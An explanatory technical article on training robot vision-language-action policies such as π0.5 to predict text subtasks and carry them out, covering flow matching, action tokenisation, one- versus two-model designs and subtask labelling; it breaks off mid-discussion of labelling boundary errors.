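# Training one robot policy to predict subtasks and carry them out

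## What the policy predicts and how it is trained

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's camera images and joint readings into motor commands. Since 2023, many researchers have built policies from vision-language models (VLMs), which are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text, and are usually pretrained on web data. A VLM trained further to output robot actions is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Some VLAs first produce a line of text naming a subtask, the next step of a longer job, and then use the same network to generate the motor commands for that step.

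A household robot told to "put away the dishes" may need several minutes to do the job. The network first outputs the subtask "pick up the plate". It then outputs commands for the arms, grippers and wheels, about a second's worth at a time, until the plate is in the gripper and a new subtask is due. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) use this example in *π0.5* to describe their model of the same name, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that has tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

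### Learning from demonstrations

Training data come mostly from people driving robots. An operator steers the arms remotely while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the commands. Imitation learning then adjusts the network's weights until the recorded commands become likely outputs for the recorded observations:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

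Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ the operator's next commands and $\theta$ the weights. A network scores well by giving high probability to the operator's commands, however it arrives at them. The objective has no term for finishing the task or understanding the instruction.

Most of a VLA's weights come from the pretrained VLM, which is called its backbone. A VLM learns by next-token prediction. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network learns to assign a probability to each token given the images and the tokens before it. π0.5 starts from PaliGemma, an open VLM with about three billion weights. The backbone supplies knowledge that robot recordings rarely contain, such as which object on an unfamiliar counter is probably a drying rack, but its pretraining does not include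 motor commands.

Most recent manipulation policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, all at once. In π0.5, a chunk holds 50 commands and covers one second of movement. Each command sets 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and base, so a chunk contains at least 900 numbers. Chunks keep a movement consistent from one moment to the next. They also limit compounding error, where a small mistake takes the robot into a position that no operator recorded, which makes the next prediction worse.

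### Two encodings of the same movement

A backbone outputs discrete tokens, but motors need continuous values. The simplest way to convert between them is to divide the range of each number into 256 bins and give each bin its own token. A two-armed shirt-folding robot with 14 numbers per command and 50 commands per second then needs 700 tokens for one second of motion. Such long sequences are a problem, and *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed that this encoding also gives a poor training signal. At high command rates, neighbouring values hardly differ, so a network can reach a low training loss by copying the previous token, and it learns little about the movement. Policies with this encoding made no progress on shirt folding.

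Their alternative, FAST, compresses the chunk first, much as JPEG compresses a picture:

1. Rescale each action dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data fall at −1 and 1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to each dimension, which rewrites the curve as a sum of slow and fast waves.
3. Multiply the wave coefficients by a constant and round them. Most of the small ones become zero.
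4. List the coefficients with the slow waves of all dimensions first, since these fix the overall shape of the movement.
5. Merge frequent combinations into single tokens with byte-pair encoding, a standard way of compressing text.

The shirt-folding chunk shrinks from 700 tokens to 53, and across robots each second of action takes roughly 30 tokens per arm. Every step except the rounding is exactly reversible. But generating actions this way is slow at run time because the backbone must produce the tokens one after another. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds for a one-second chunk on a desktop graphics card, compared with about 100 milliseconds for the method described next.

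That method is flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action chunk by predicting the direction of change. Training takes a recorded chunk $A$, draws a chunk of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, picks a mixing time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau=0$ the blend is pure noise and at $\tau=1$ it is the operator's movement. The network receives the blend, the mixing time and the context $c$ (the observation and the words), and its output $v_\theta$ should match the straight line from noise to movement:

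$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,c) - (A-\epsilon)\big\|^2$$

At run time there is no recorded chunk, so the policy draws fresh noise and moves it in small steps along the predicted direction, $A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta$. π0.5 uses ten steps of $\delta = 0.1$. If the operator's command for one joint was 0.8 and the noise was −0.4, the correct direction is 1.2. A quarter of the way along, the blend is −0.1, and the remaining three quarters of 1.2 bring it to 0.8. Because the starting noise differs each time, the policy can produce either of two good grasps from opposite sides of a plate. A network trained with a plain squared-error loss on the commands would tend towards the average of the two grasps and hit the plate.

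Anyone who implements this from the papers should check the sign of the training target. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of π0.5, gives the target as noise minus action, and the π0.5 paper repeats it. But π0's update rule moves from noise to action by adding the predicted direction, which works only if the target is action minus noise. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prints the target with the correct sign.

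In both π0 and π0.5, the action expert does the flow matching. It is a separate set of about 300 million weights, much smaller than the backbone, and it starts from random values. At every layer, it takes in the backbone's features through attention, the operation by which one position in a transformer receives information from others. Backbone positions receive nothing from the expert, so the backbone can process the images and words once per chunk while only the expert runs ten times. This accounts for much of the gain in speed.

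π0.5 uses both encodings. The action tokens give the backbone a fast way to learn about movement during training, and the flow-matching output drives the robot. An attention mask hides each encoding from the other, since the expert could otherwise copy the answer out of the tokens. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{flow}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the next-token loss on subtask words and action tokens alike, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the flow-matching term. Whether $L_{\text{flow}}$ may also change the backbone is a separate choice, because a stop-gradient can confine its effect to the expert.

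### One model, two factors

Black and colleagues write the whole policy as a joint probability of subtask and actions, and split it in two:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H},\,\hat\ell \mid o_t,\ell) \;=\; \pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o_t,\ell)\;\cdot\;\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\hat\ell)$$

- $o_t$ is the observation: the camera images and the robot's own configuration (joint angles, gripper positions, torso height, base velocity).
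- $\ell$ is the overall instruction, "put away the dishes".
- $\hat\ell$ is the subtask that the model outputs as text, "pick up the plate".
- $a_{t:t+H}$ is the action chunk.
- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and the same $\theta$ appears in both factors. The backbone serves both, while the action expert serves only the second.

The policy uses the first factor to choose the next subtask and the second to turn that subtask into movement. It runs the first less often, so several action chunks can follow from one subtask.

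By the ordinary rules of probability, the second factor in the equation could depend on both the original instruction $\ell$ and the subtask $\hat\ell$, but π0.5 assumes that it doesn't depend on $\ell$ once $\hat\ell$ is given. The instruction therefore affects the movement only through the subtask, and "pick up the plate" is the only wording that the action factor receives.

Both factors learn from demonstrations in which people have labelled each segment with its subtask. The logarithm of their product is a sum, so the training objective has one term for predicting the label and one for predicting the operator's movement given the label. Neither term compares the policy's generated movements with its generated subtasks.

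In 2023 two Google models, the planner PaLM-E and then RT-2, the first model called a VLA, were trained on a mix of robot and web data (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) then queried one VLM twice at each step. The first query returned a phrase such as "move arm forward", and the second returned the action given that phrase, the image and the overall task. π0.5 doesn't give the overall task to its action step. In February 2025 *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) split the work between two models that started from the same VLM, one to issue short commands and one to carry them out. In April 2025 π0.5 brought both jobs back into one network. Newer systems such as *τ0-VLA* (2026) still generate a subtask first and condition the actions on it.

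### Why the words may not steer the motion

The factorisation does not guarantee that the robot will do what the text names. The action factor is conditioned on $o_t$ as well as $\hat\ell$, so it could give the same movements whatever the text and still satisfy the equation.

In a hypothetical dataset, operators faced a counter with a plate and a cup and reached for the plate 70 percent of the time. The model trained on it outputs "pick up the plate" in 70 percent of trials and "pick up the cup" in the rest. One version of the action factor always moves towards the named object, while another ignores the text and moves towards the plate in 70 percent of trials. Over a long run the two robots lift the plate equally often, so nobody could distinguish them by looking at the state of the kitchen. Comparing text with movement trial by trial does distinguish them, although the second robot's movements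 still match its text 58 percent of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Imitation learning does push against the second version, because the label helps to predict what the operator did. Lian and colleagues show that this pressure has a ceiling. In their argument the words are whole instructions, but it holds for subtasks too:

$$I(\hat\ell;a\mid o) \;=\; H(\hat\ell\mid o) - H(\hat\ell\mid a,o) \;\le\; H(\hat\ell\mid o)$$

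The left side is the information that words and actions share once the scene is known, which equals the most a network can gain in average log-likelihood by using the words. The right side is the uncertainty about the words given only the scene. On the imaginary counter, it is 0.88 bits. If the operators had always begun with the plate, it would be zero, and using the text would not improve the network's average log-likelihood in training.

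Robot datasets come close to that case fairly often. Operators tend to repeat one task in one setting, so seeing a cabinet is nearly enough to infer the instruction "open the cabinet". Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a demonstration contains many image-action pairs but typically only one instruction, so language is the least varied part of the data.

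To test how far vision alone could go, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instruction masked out. It succeeded 44.6 percent of the time on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, against 47.8 percent for the same model with instructions. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of tasks, the model without instructions succeeded 90.2 percent of the time on the Spatial suite, 99.6 on Object and 86.0 on Long. On Goal, where several tasks share one scene, it succeeded only 9.8 percent of the time, against 97.4 with instructions. A policy can therefore infer the task from most of these scenes, but one that is given instructions may still use them.

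A swapped instruction tests that more directly. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, kept the scene and success criterion of one LIBERO task but gave the policy the instruction from another, so any success came without help from the words. For π0.5, the share of normal success that depended on the right instruction was 27 percent on Spatial, 67 on Object, 100 on Goal and 39 on Long. The Long figure is harder to interpret, because the robot could not have carried out the swapped instructions in those scenes. The shares are also upper bounds, since a wrong instruction can mislead the policy. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar split for OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA. The instruction has little effect on its motion where the layout of the scene predicts the task. So the same policy can depend entirely on language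 in one set of scenes and much less in another. These results concern instructions that people supply, and subtasks that the policy predicts need a separate test.

It happens on real robots too. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, show an example in which π0 is told to put a spoon in a bin and picks up a piece of trash instead. Pertsch and colleagues found that π0 often failed to follow instructions on everyday table-top tasks, and that the version with FAST tokens followed them more closely.

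Subtask labels could make the problem better or worse. They split one long demonstration into many differently worded pieces, which adds some of the variety that Xu and colleagues find missing. But a late subtask can be easy to guess from the picture, as when the gripper is already holding a plate above the sink, and then the text adds almost nothing.

### Reading the subtask as a forecast

A policy whose text only loosely matches its movements might still put the dishes away, but the mismatch matters because people can act on the text. Someone who reads "pick up the knife" has a moment to stop the robot before the gripper closes. In RT-H, a person can replace the predicted phrase "move arm forward" with "move arm left", and the model works out the new motion from the corrected phrase. Hi Robot accepts remarks such as "that's not trash" during a task and immediately recomputes its command.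 These interventions are effective only to the extent that the text governs the motion.

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a case where the link failed. A planning VLM correctly issued "grasp the screw", but the low-level policy grasped some other object every time. The planner could tell the robot to drop the object, but repeating the subtask did not reliably fix the behaviour. Someone reading only the text would have seen a sensible plan throughout. That system used two models, but the π0.5 factorisation does not rule out the same failure within a single model.

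A smaller difficulty is that the text updates less often than the motion. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such guidance can be out of date by a full update interval, plus any delay in computing and sending it. A brief mismatch between text and movement may therefore mean only that the text is old.

Plan adherence is the share of predicted subtasks that the robot then attempts or, on a stricter count, achieves. A robot that reaches for the plate and drops it has attempted "pick up the plate" but not achieved it. The count of attempts matters more to someone who may have to stop the robot, while the stricter count matters more to someone who needs the task finished.

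## Choosing one model, two models or subtask prediction in training only

Developers use subtask labels in three main designs. π0.5 uses one network to predict both the subtask and the movement. Hi Robot and several later systems use two networks, a planner that outputs the subtask and an executor that turns it into motor commands. The third design trains a single network on subtask prediction but skips that prediction when the robot runs, so the policy goes straight from the overall instruction to movement.

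A single network that writes its subtasks needs only one set of weights in memory. But the robot has to wait while the network generates text, unless it keeps acting on an old subtask. The text and action losses may also push the backbone's weights in opposite directions. Separate planner and executor networks can run at the same time, and a developer can enlarge or retrain the planner without changing the executor. However, two networks take more memory, the second model also has to be trained, and the planner may choose subtasks the executor does badly. Predicting subtasks only in training requires the least computation at run time, but then people have no subtask to read or correct.

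### Seven sources of subtasks for π0.5

Black and colleagues compared seven ways of supplying π0.5 with subtasks, all in unfamiliar rooms.

| Condition | Source of the subtask at run time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | π0.5 | Best |
| Human | An expert who picks each subtask | Below the full model |
| Implicit | None, although training included subtask prediction | Second best of the models |
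| No subtask data | None, and training left out subtask prediction | Significantly worse |
| No verbal instructions | A version of π0.5 trained without examples of people directing a robot step by step | Significantly worse |
| No web data | A version of π0.5 trained without web images and text | Significantly worse |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's general-purpose model, with a task description and a list of the most common labels | Worst |

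In the two conditions with no subtask, the action step received the overall instruction instead. All the policies did four household tasks, and a rubric gave points for each stage:

- **Dishes in sink (8 points).** Four dishes start near the sink. The robot earns a point for picking up each one and another for placing it in the sink.
- **Items in drawer (4 points).** There is a point each for picking up the object, opening the drawer, putting the object in, and closing the drawer on it.
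- **Laundry in basket (3 points).** The robot earns points for picking a garment off the floor, for getting it into or onto the basket, and for getting it fully inside.
- **Make the bed (5 points).** Covering the sheets with the blanket earns a point, as does placing each of two pillows at the head. A very neat blanket and very neat pillows earn one more each.

The score is the percentage of available points. Points depend only on what happens to the dishes, laundry and bedding, so the score does not measure how well a policy follows its plan. Each policy had ten trials per task, or 40 in total, and the team alternated between policies so that changes in the rooms would affect them all. They excluded episodes they had to cancel, for example after a robot failure.

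The human was supposed to be an upper bound, but surprisingly the full model scored higher. One possible reason is that π0.5 learned to word and time its subtasks like the labels its action step learned from, while a person may choose equally sensible steps but word or time them differently. Black and colleagues explain the lead over GPT-4 in a similar way, saying that training on robot data teaches the model strategies that help its own low-level policy succeed. Chance could also explain some of the lead over the human. If scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points across trials, the difference between two 40-trial averages has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The paper's discussion calls several of the gaps significant, but not the lead over the human.

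For anyone deciding whether to generate text at all, the implicit condition is the most informative. It used the same weights as the full model and left out only the step of writing the subtask. The total benefit of subtask labels therefore splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{no data}} \;=\; \underbrace{(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{implicit}})}_{\text{writing the subtask}} \;+\; \underbrace{(S_{\text{implicit}} - S_{\text{no data}})}_{\text{training on subtasks}}$$

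where $S$ is the average score in each condition. Black and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the benefit comes from training. A likely mechanism is that the backbone can only predict "pick up the plate" if its features distinguish the moment before the grasp from the moment after it, and the plate from the cup next to it. The action expert reads the same features, so it can use that information whether or not the network ever outputs the words.

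Much of the gain from subtask labels therefore need not depend on the policy using the subtasks it writes. If task scores rise after a developer adds labels, that doesn't show that the robot's movements follow the text.

The effect also depended on the task. Leaving out subtask data substantially lowered scores on the dishes and drawer tasks. The drawer score also fell sharply when the planner had no web data, which fits a task that requires knowledge of many kinds of object. Laundry was less sensitive to the choice of planner. The paper also lists the dishes as insensitive, but this contradicts what it says a few lines earlier, and "dishes" may be a mistake for "bed".

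### A controlled comparison in small models

These experiments do not compare one network with two equally well-trained ones. The separate planners were a person, GPT-4 and versions of π0.5 with less data. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-OS*, came closer to that comparison by building four variants from the same parts:

- **Action-only.** The network goes from images and instruction to actions without any planning.
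- **Implicit.** The same network has extra planning heads, which are small output networks attached to the backbone. They add a loss during training and do not run on the robot.
- **Explicit.** The network generates a plan first, and the action head attends to the planning heads' internal features at every layer.
- **Hierarchical.** A separate executor receives the finished plan, along with the camera images and joint readings. No gradient passes between planner and executor.

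Gao and colleagues call both the implicit and explicit variants "integrated" designs. All four variants used Qwen2.5 backbones, with half a billion parameters in the main comparison. The researchers kept each added head to about 5 percent of the backbone's size so that extra capacity would not explain the results.

They also varied the form of the plan. A language plan contained the subtask together with reasons, the next move, the gripper position and the location of objects. A visual plan used special tokens to mark objects and paths in the image, and an image plan was a predicted picture of the scene a short time ahead. The test was LIBERO-Long, which has ten simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The action-only model succeeded 66.0 percent of the time, and the others did as follows:

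| Form of plan | Implicit (%) | Explicit (%) | Hierarchical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 68.0 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| Visual | 71.0 | 52.5 | 69.0 |
| Future image | 72.5 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| All three | 71.7 | 50.7 | 74.2 |

Gao and colleagues favour separate models, which had the highest score in the table. But the best implicit model, which was trained on language and image plans but did not generate them at run time, reached 73.3 percent, and a one-point gap is weak evidence when each figure averages three checkpoints over 20 rollouts. The language row is the relevant one for a policy that plans in words. In that row, separate models did slightly worse than a model with no planning, and the implicit model did best. The implicit condition also did well in π0.5.

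The explicit variant is the closest to π0.5's design, and it did badly with almost every form of plan. Gao and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up over a long plan. Plans typically ran to about 2,000 tokens, compared with 8 for the actions. The action head also had no direct access to the images or instruction, so it could not easily recover from a bad plan. In one example, the separate executor corrected its behaviour after the same planning errors that had made the explicit model fail.

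On other benchmarks, the integrated and hierarchical models performed similarly, and both did better than the action-only model. When a real robot handled cloth, jeans and rope, the action-only model succeeded 28.5 percent of the time, the integrated model 35.4 percent and the hierarchical model 33.6 percent. On two-armed tasks in simulation, the figures were 21, 28 and 29 percent, in the same order. The claim that hierarchical models generalise best rests on a test with changed colours, lighting, objects and camera positions, in which all three models nearly always failed. The hierarchical model succeeded 7.4 percent of the time, the integrated model 6.2 percent and the action-only model 6.1 percent.

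A single network can learn from planning data with no robot actions just as well as separate models can, though this is often cited as another advantage of separate models. Gao and colleagues trained the backbone and planning heads on plans from 90 other tasks, then trained the whole model on LIBERO-Long. The added plans raised success by 5.8 points for the integrated model and 5.6 for the hierarchical one.

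#### Separate scores for planning and execution

A task can fail because of poor planning or poor execution, so Gao and colleagues also scored the two separately. They divided each LIBERO-Long task into subtasks by hand and reset the simulator to the start of each one. The planning score is the share of these starting points at which the model produced a correct plan. The execution score is the share at which the separate executor succeeded when given the correct plan.

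With language plans, the separate planner scored 0.81 and the implicit model's planning head scored 0.79. The executor scored 0.84 with language plans, 0.93 with visual plans and 0.90 with future images, so language plans were the hardest to carry out. The paper's introduction states that execution was harder than planning for every kind of plan, but with language plans the executor scored higher than both the planner and the planning head.

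The execution score resembles the strict count of plan adherence, but it is easier to score well on because the plans were correct and each attempt began from a clean state. A robot in the middle of a real task has to start from wherever the last subtask left it.

#### Why the result differs from π0.5's

Gao and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than Black and colleagues did with π0.5. The backbones of their main models had half a billion parameters, compared with about three billion in π0.5. Their LIBERO-Long models learned from 500 demonstrations, and every experiment used fewer than 10,000 trajectories. π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of household data from mobile robots and much more data from other sources. Gao and colleagues advise against using more than half a billion parameters with roughly 5,000 demonstrations, which suggests that a shortage of data limited their models.

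The tasks also differ. LIBERO-Long uses simulated scenes that appear in the demonstrations, while π0.5 had to work in unfamiliar rooms for minutes at a time. Choosing the next step is harder in such rooms, and the knowledge a backbone gained from web data matters more.

The designs also differ. π0.5 writes a few words where the explicit variant wrote a long structured plan, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. The separate executor in VLA-OS also received extra image and language features from other pretrained networks, to make up for losing access to the backbone. Either difference could explain why the separate executor beat the explicit model, even if separation itself gives no advantage. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the planning and action losses may conflict, because their variants tended to do better when action training had less influence on the VLM. If so, a stop-gradient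 might give a single network some of the benefit of separation.

The comparison does show how much computing time long plans take. Training the hierarchical model with language plans took about 33 hours on eight A100 GPUs (22,000 steps at 5.4 seconds each), compared with about 7 hours for image plans. At run time, a language plan took 1.92 seconds and an image plan took 0.09 seconds. A short subtask takes less time, but the network still has to generate it token by token.

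### How π0.7 and τ0-VLA divide the work

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, which moved the choice of subtask into a separate high-level policy. That policy has the same architecture as the executor and starts from its weights. It takes in the camera images, the overall task and the subtasks so far, and outputs the next subtask. A person can supply the subtask instead, or the executor can run without one.

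The executor's prompt contains both the task and the subtask, for example "Task: peel vegetables. Subtask: pick up the peeler." The action step in π0.5 does not receive the task. Including it should help the executor when the subtask is vague, but the robot could also pursue the task in a way that does not match the subtask.

π0.7 can add a picture of the goal. An image generator with 14 billion parameters takes the subtask and predicts how the scene should look when the robot has finished it. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle, but a picture can. A quarter of the executor's training examples include a goal image, and 30 percent of those omit the subtask text, so the executor also learns to work from the image alone.

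Generating a goal image takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 GPUs, while the executor takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to produce a chunk, depending on its inputs. The subtask and the image therefore come from separate threads, and the executor uses the newest version of each. The robot never stops to wait for a new subtask or image, but it may act for a while on one that is out of date.

A separate planner also lets people teach the robot new tasks by talking to it. Ai and colleagues had a person talk the robot through jobs such as loading an air fryer, then trained the planner on those instructions. The resulting autonomous system roughly matched the coached one on five tasks, and nobody had to steer the arms to collect new demonstrations. The executor doesn't change, so it keeps its existing skills. The experiments compare π0.7 with earlier models and with human coaching, so they do not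 show how well a single-network version would have performed.

τ0-VLA, from the robotics company AgiBot and academic partners, goes further in separating the two roles. Its planner starts from a VLM with nine billion parameters and its executor from one with two billion. The executor receives only the subtask, as in π0.5. The planner also keeps a written memory of what the robot has done, which it updates before choosing each subtask.

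*τ0-VLA* includes a useful comparison in which the same executor received either the whole instruction or subtasks from the planner. Each version had ten trials on each of four long tasks:

| Task | Whole instruction | Subtasks from planner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Prepare ingredients | 2/10 | 4/10 |
| Cook tomato and egg | 0/10 | 4/10 |
| Make milk tea | 5/10 | 5/10 |
| Average | 27.5% | 45.0% |

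More than half of the improvement came from cooking. Salt is hard to see once it is in the pan, so without a memory the robot tended to add it twice or not at all, and either mistake counted as failure. The planner's record of past steps solved that problem. A single network could also have such a memory, so this part of the gain is weak evidence on whether the planner and executor should have separate weights. The overall difference, 18 successes in 40 trials against 11, is also fairly uncertain.

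The larger planner does let the system use more computation on difficult choices. When the planner's confidence is low, it proposes several subtasks, an image model predicts the result of each, and a value model scores the results. The system can repeat this process to look several steps ahead before choosing a subtask. With this search, success rose from 5 to 7 out of 10 on milk tea, from 6 to 9 on sorting books by height, and from 5 to 7 on cleaning a room. The executor was the same throughout, so the gains came from better choices of subtask.

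### Writing subtasks at run time, and how often

*PDRVLA* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) again tested written subtasks in a single network. The model, from Peking University and JD.com, has a backbone of four billion parameters. It generates a subtask, adds it to the original instruction as the "current step", and processes the longer text in a second pass to produce actions.

On LIBERO-Plus, which repeats the LIBERO tasks under seven kinds of change, the same trained model ran with and without this step. Writing subtasks raised success from 89.93 to 90.23 percent, or about 30 more successes in 10,030 test cases. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.42 points, so the true effect could be zero.

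The average change is small because gains in some conditions offset losses in others. Success rose by 1.16 points when the robot started in an unusual position, by 1.00 with a different camera view, by 0.93 with sensor noise and by 0.26 with a different layout of objects. It fell by 0.78 points with reworded instructions, 0.61 with different lighting and 0.37 with different backgrounds. The drop on reworded instructions may come from the extra step of predicting a subtask, since a network that misreads an unfamiliar phrase could write the wrong subtask and then act on it. All of these differences are small enough that the tests need repeating.

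Wang and colleagues also trained a policy to write longer text that describes the scene, assesses progress and gives the next motion. Training on this text raised success on LIBERO's Long suite from 92.8 percent to 96.0 percent when the robot did not generate the text, and to 95.6 percent when it did. On the Long tasks of LIBERO-Plus, success was 65.18 percent without this training, 69.87 percent with training alone and 68.72 percent with both training and generation. Across all of LIBERO-Plus, though, both versions trained on the text did slightly worse than the policy without this training. On long tasks, as in π0.5 and VLA-OS, training on the text brings most or all of the benefit.

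Written subtasks mattered more on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks on which the policies failed most of the time. Wang and colleagues ran eight tasks with 100 episodes each and varied how often the network wrote a new subtask. Between updates, the network kept the old text but still received new images. A chunk here is eight commands. The comparison policy without subtasks was trained separately.

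| | No subtasks | Every chunk | Every 8 chunks | Every 32 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, all eight tasks (%) | 26.25 | 32.25 | 32.13 | 20.63 |
| Choosing a cutting tool (%) | 46 | 60 | 50 | 33 |
| Loading a dishwasher (%) | 48 | 55 | 58 | 33 |
| Arranging tea (%) | 7 | 15 | 22 | 16 |
| Successive subtasks that differ (%) | – | 11.6 | 26.5 | 56.1 |

Updating every eight chunks worked as well on average as updating every chunk, with an eighth as much text generation. Wang and colleagues point out that results differed on individual tasks, such as those with the cutting tool and the tea. With 100 episodes per task, differences of seven or ten points could easily be chance, but the drop at 32 chunks is much too large to be explained that way.

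That fall is also evidence that the subtask text influenced this policy's movements. The weights were the same at all three intervals and the images were always current, so only the age of the subtask differed. If the action step had ignored the text, old subtasks would have done no harm. Current subtasks helped, but with old ones the policy did worse than the separately trained policy that had no subtasks.

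The last row of the table suggests something about how steady the subtasks were. With an update every chunk, 11.6 percent of subtasks differed from the one before. If each of those changes were independent and lasting, about 63 percent of subtasks eight chunks apart would differ:

$$1 - (1 - 0.116)^8 \approx 0.63$$

The measured figure was 26.5 percent, so some of the changes at the shorter interval were probably brief switches to another subtask and back, or they came in clusters. Longer intervals skip some of these brief switches, which may be why they do so little harm until the text becomes seriously out of date.

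The right interval between subtask updates depends on how long a typical subtask lasts, so a setting of eight chunks does not carry over directly from one model to another. Eight chunks cover 64 commands in PDRVLA but would cover 400 in π0.5, which has longer chunks. A developer can measure subtask length by updating at every chunk on a few trial runs and recording when the subtask changes without reverting, then choose an interval well below the usual time between changes. π0.7 applies a related rule to its goal images, which it replaces when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first.

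The same recordings will show whether the planner keeps changing its output without making progress. Black and colleagues saw this in π0.5, which sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. A longer interval would reduce this switching, but the robot would also spend longer on each wrong subtask.

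## Labelling subtasks and arranging text and actions in each example

A raw robot recording usually comes with one instruction for the whole job. Before training, someone has to divide the recording into steps and name each one. These choices determine the text the network learns to generate and the words that accompany each movement.

### From a recording to labelled frames

Each label needs a start frame, an end frame and a phrase. In *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), annotators divide every demonstration by hand into intervals with no gaps or overlaps. One of the tasks, pressing buttons in a remembered colour order, has eight segments per episode. *METIS* (2025) uses a stricter format, in which the annotator names the action, the hand that performs it and the target object if there is one. A final "End" label marks the finished task, so the network has something to output when no step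 remains.

A program then copies the phrase onto every frame in its interval. If "pick up the plate" covers the first ten seconds of a recording at 50 frames per second, those ten seconds become 500 training examples. Each example contains the images and joint readings at that moment, the overall instruction, the phrase, and the chunk of commands the operator sent next.

Clerical mistakes at this stage can attach a set of labels to the wrong recording. *Beyond Linear Decodability* matches labels to recordings by a permanent identifier, because an episode's position in the dataset changes when a format conversion removes other episodes. Software then checks for missing segments, gaps, overlaps and a final interval that does not end with the recording. Finally, a person plays back the three camera streams next to the joint and gripper curves and the segment timeline.

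The length of a segment is a design choice. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) treats the grasp, carry and release of an object as one subtask, and starts a new one only when the object or type of action changes, or a long pause marks a new goal. Other datasets use shorter segments. Wu, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *AIRoA-0*, describe a two-armed system trained on 16,151 hours of people working with handheld grippers, divided into 10.65 million subtasks averaging about 5.5 seconds. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) labels the same episodes at three levels (the whole task, the subtask, and single movements such as a reach or a grasp) and gives each several phrasings.

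Short segments tie the words more closely to the motion, but they also create more boundaries to misplace. Segments of any length need a consistent rule for where they start and end. If "pick up the plate" ends at the grasp in some recordings and above the sink in others, the same label describes two different movements.

### Human labels, automatic labels and spoken subtasks

The people who labelled π0.5's subtasks also marked the relevant objects with boxes, and the network learned to predict the boxes before the subtask.

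Hand labelling becomes expensive in large collections, so most recent projects use a VLM. Wang and colleagues kept existing labels and used a VLM with 27 billion parameters to label the remaining datasets. The resulting collection covers 1.88 million episodes and 20,101 hours. The VLM processed only 78 million frames, or 4.4 percent of the total, and a program spread its labels to the frames in between. Labelling with a VLM can be cheap. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) paid about $900 to have Google's Gemini models divide and describe a public robot dataset, and checked a random subset by hand.

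Sparse sampling reduces the number of frames a VLM must process, but it also limits how precisely the VLM can place a boundary. At one frame per second, the images don't show exactly when the gripper closed between two frames, but the robot's own readings can. *Grounded in Time* (2026) first splits the recording using rules based on the robot's state, then has a VLM name the segments and refine their boundaries. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) has GPT-5.5 propose rough segments, refine each boundary using nearby images and changes in the robot's state and actions, and check the finished sequence for consistency.

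*Cortex* (2026) starts from an ordered list of subtask names and infers where each begins. The fixed order prevents labels from returning to an earlier step, so the method is probably less suitable for a demonstration in which the operator drops something and has to repeat a step.

Few projects publish an error rate for automatic labels, but Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025) do in *OneTwoVLA*. They gave Gemini 2.5 a list of subtasks and 32 evenly spaced frames from each demonstration, and asked it to find the intervals between subtasks, when one step was complete, the next had not begun, and the gripper was open, empty and away from the table. On a cooking task, human reviewers judged 81.5 percent of the intervals correct. In a three-minute recording, 32 frames are almost six seconds apart, which may explain some of the errors.

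Spoken subtasks come from an expert who watches the robot run a trained low-level policy and tells it what to do next, one subtask at a time. Black and colleagues collected such examples for the second stage of π0.5's training, where they made up about 11 percent of the subtask-prediction data from mobile robots and had a large effect on task scores. The expert chooses the words before the robot moves, whereas an annotator describes a movement that has already happened. The expert also has to respond to whatever the policy has done, including its mistakes, so these examples cover situations that are rarer in recordings of skilled operators.

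Spoken subtasks are better for teaching a policy which step to choose than how to move. The policy itself produced the movements in these recordings, so "pick up the cup" may be paired with a failed grasp or a reach for the plate. Labelled demonstrations by people are a safer source for teaching the motion.

### When a boundary is in the wrong place

Wu, Matsushima and Ota explain in *See Less, Specify More* (June 2026) how boundary errors enter the training data. Their method assigns every frame to exactly one subtask, so a frame near a transition can receive the phrase for the previous or next subtask. The images and commands in such an example are correct, but the phrase doesn't match them.

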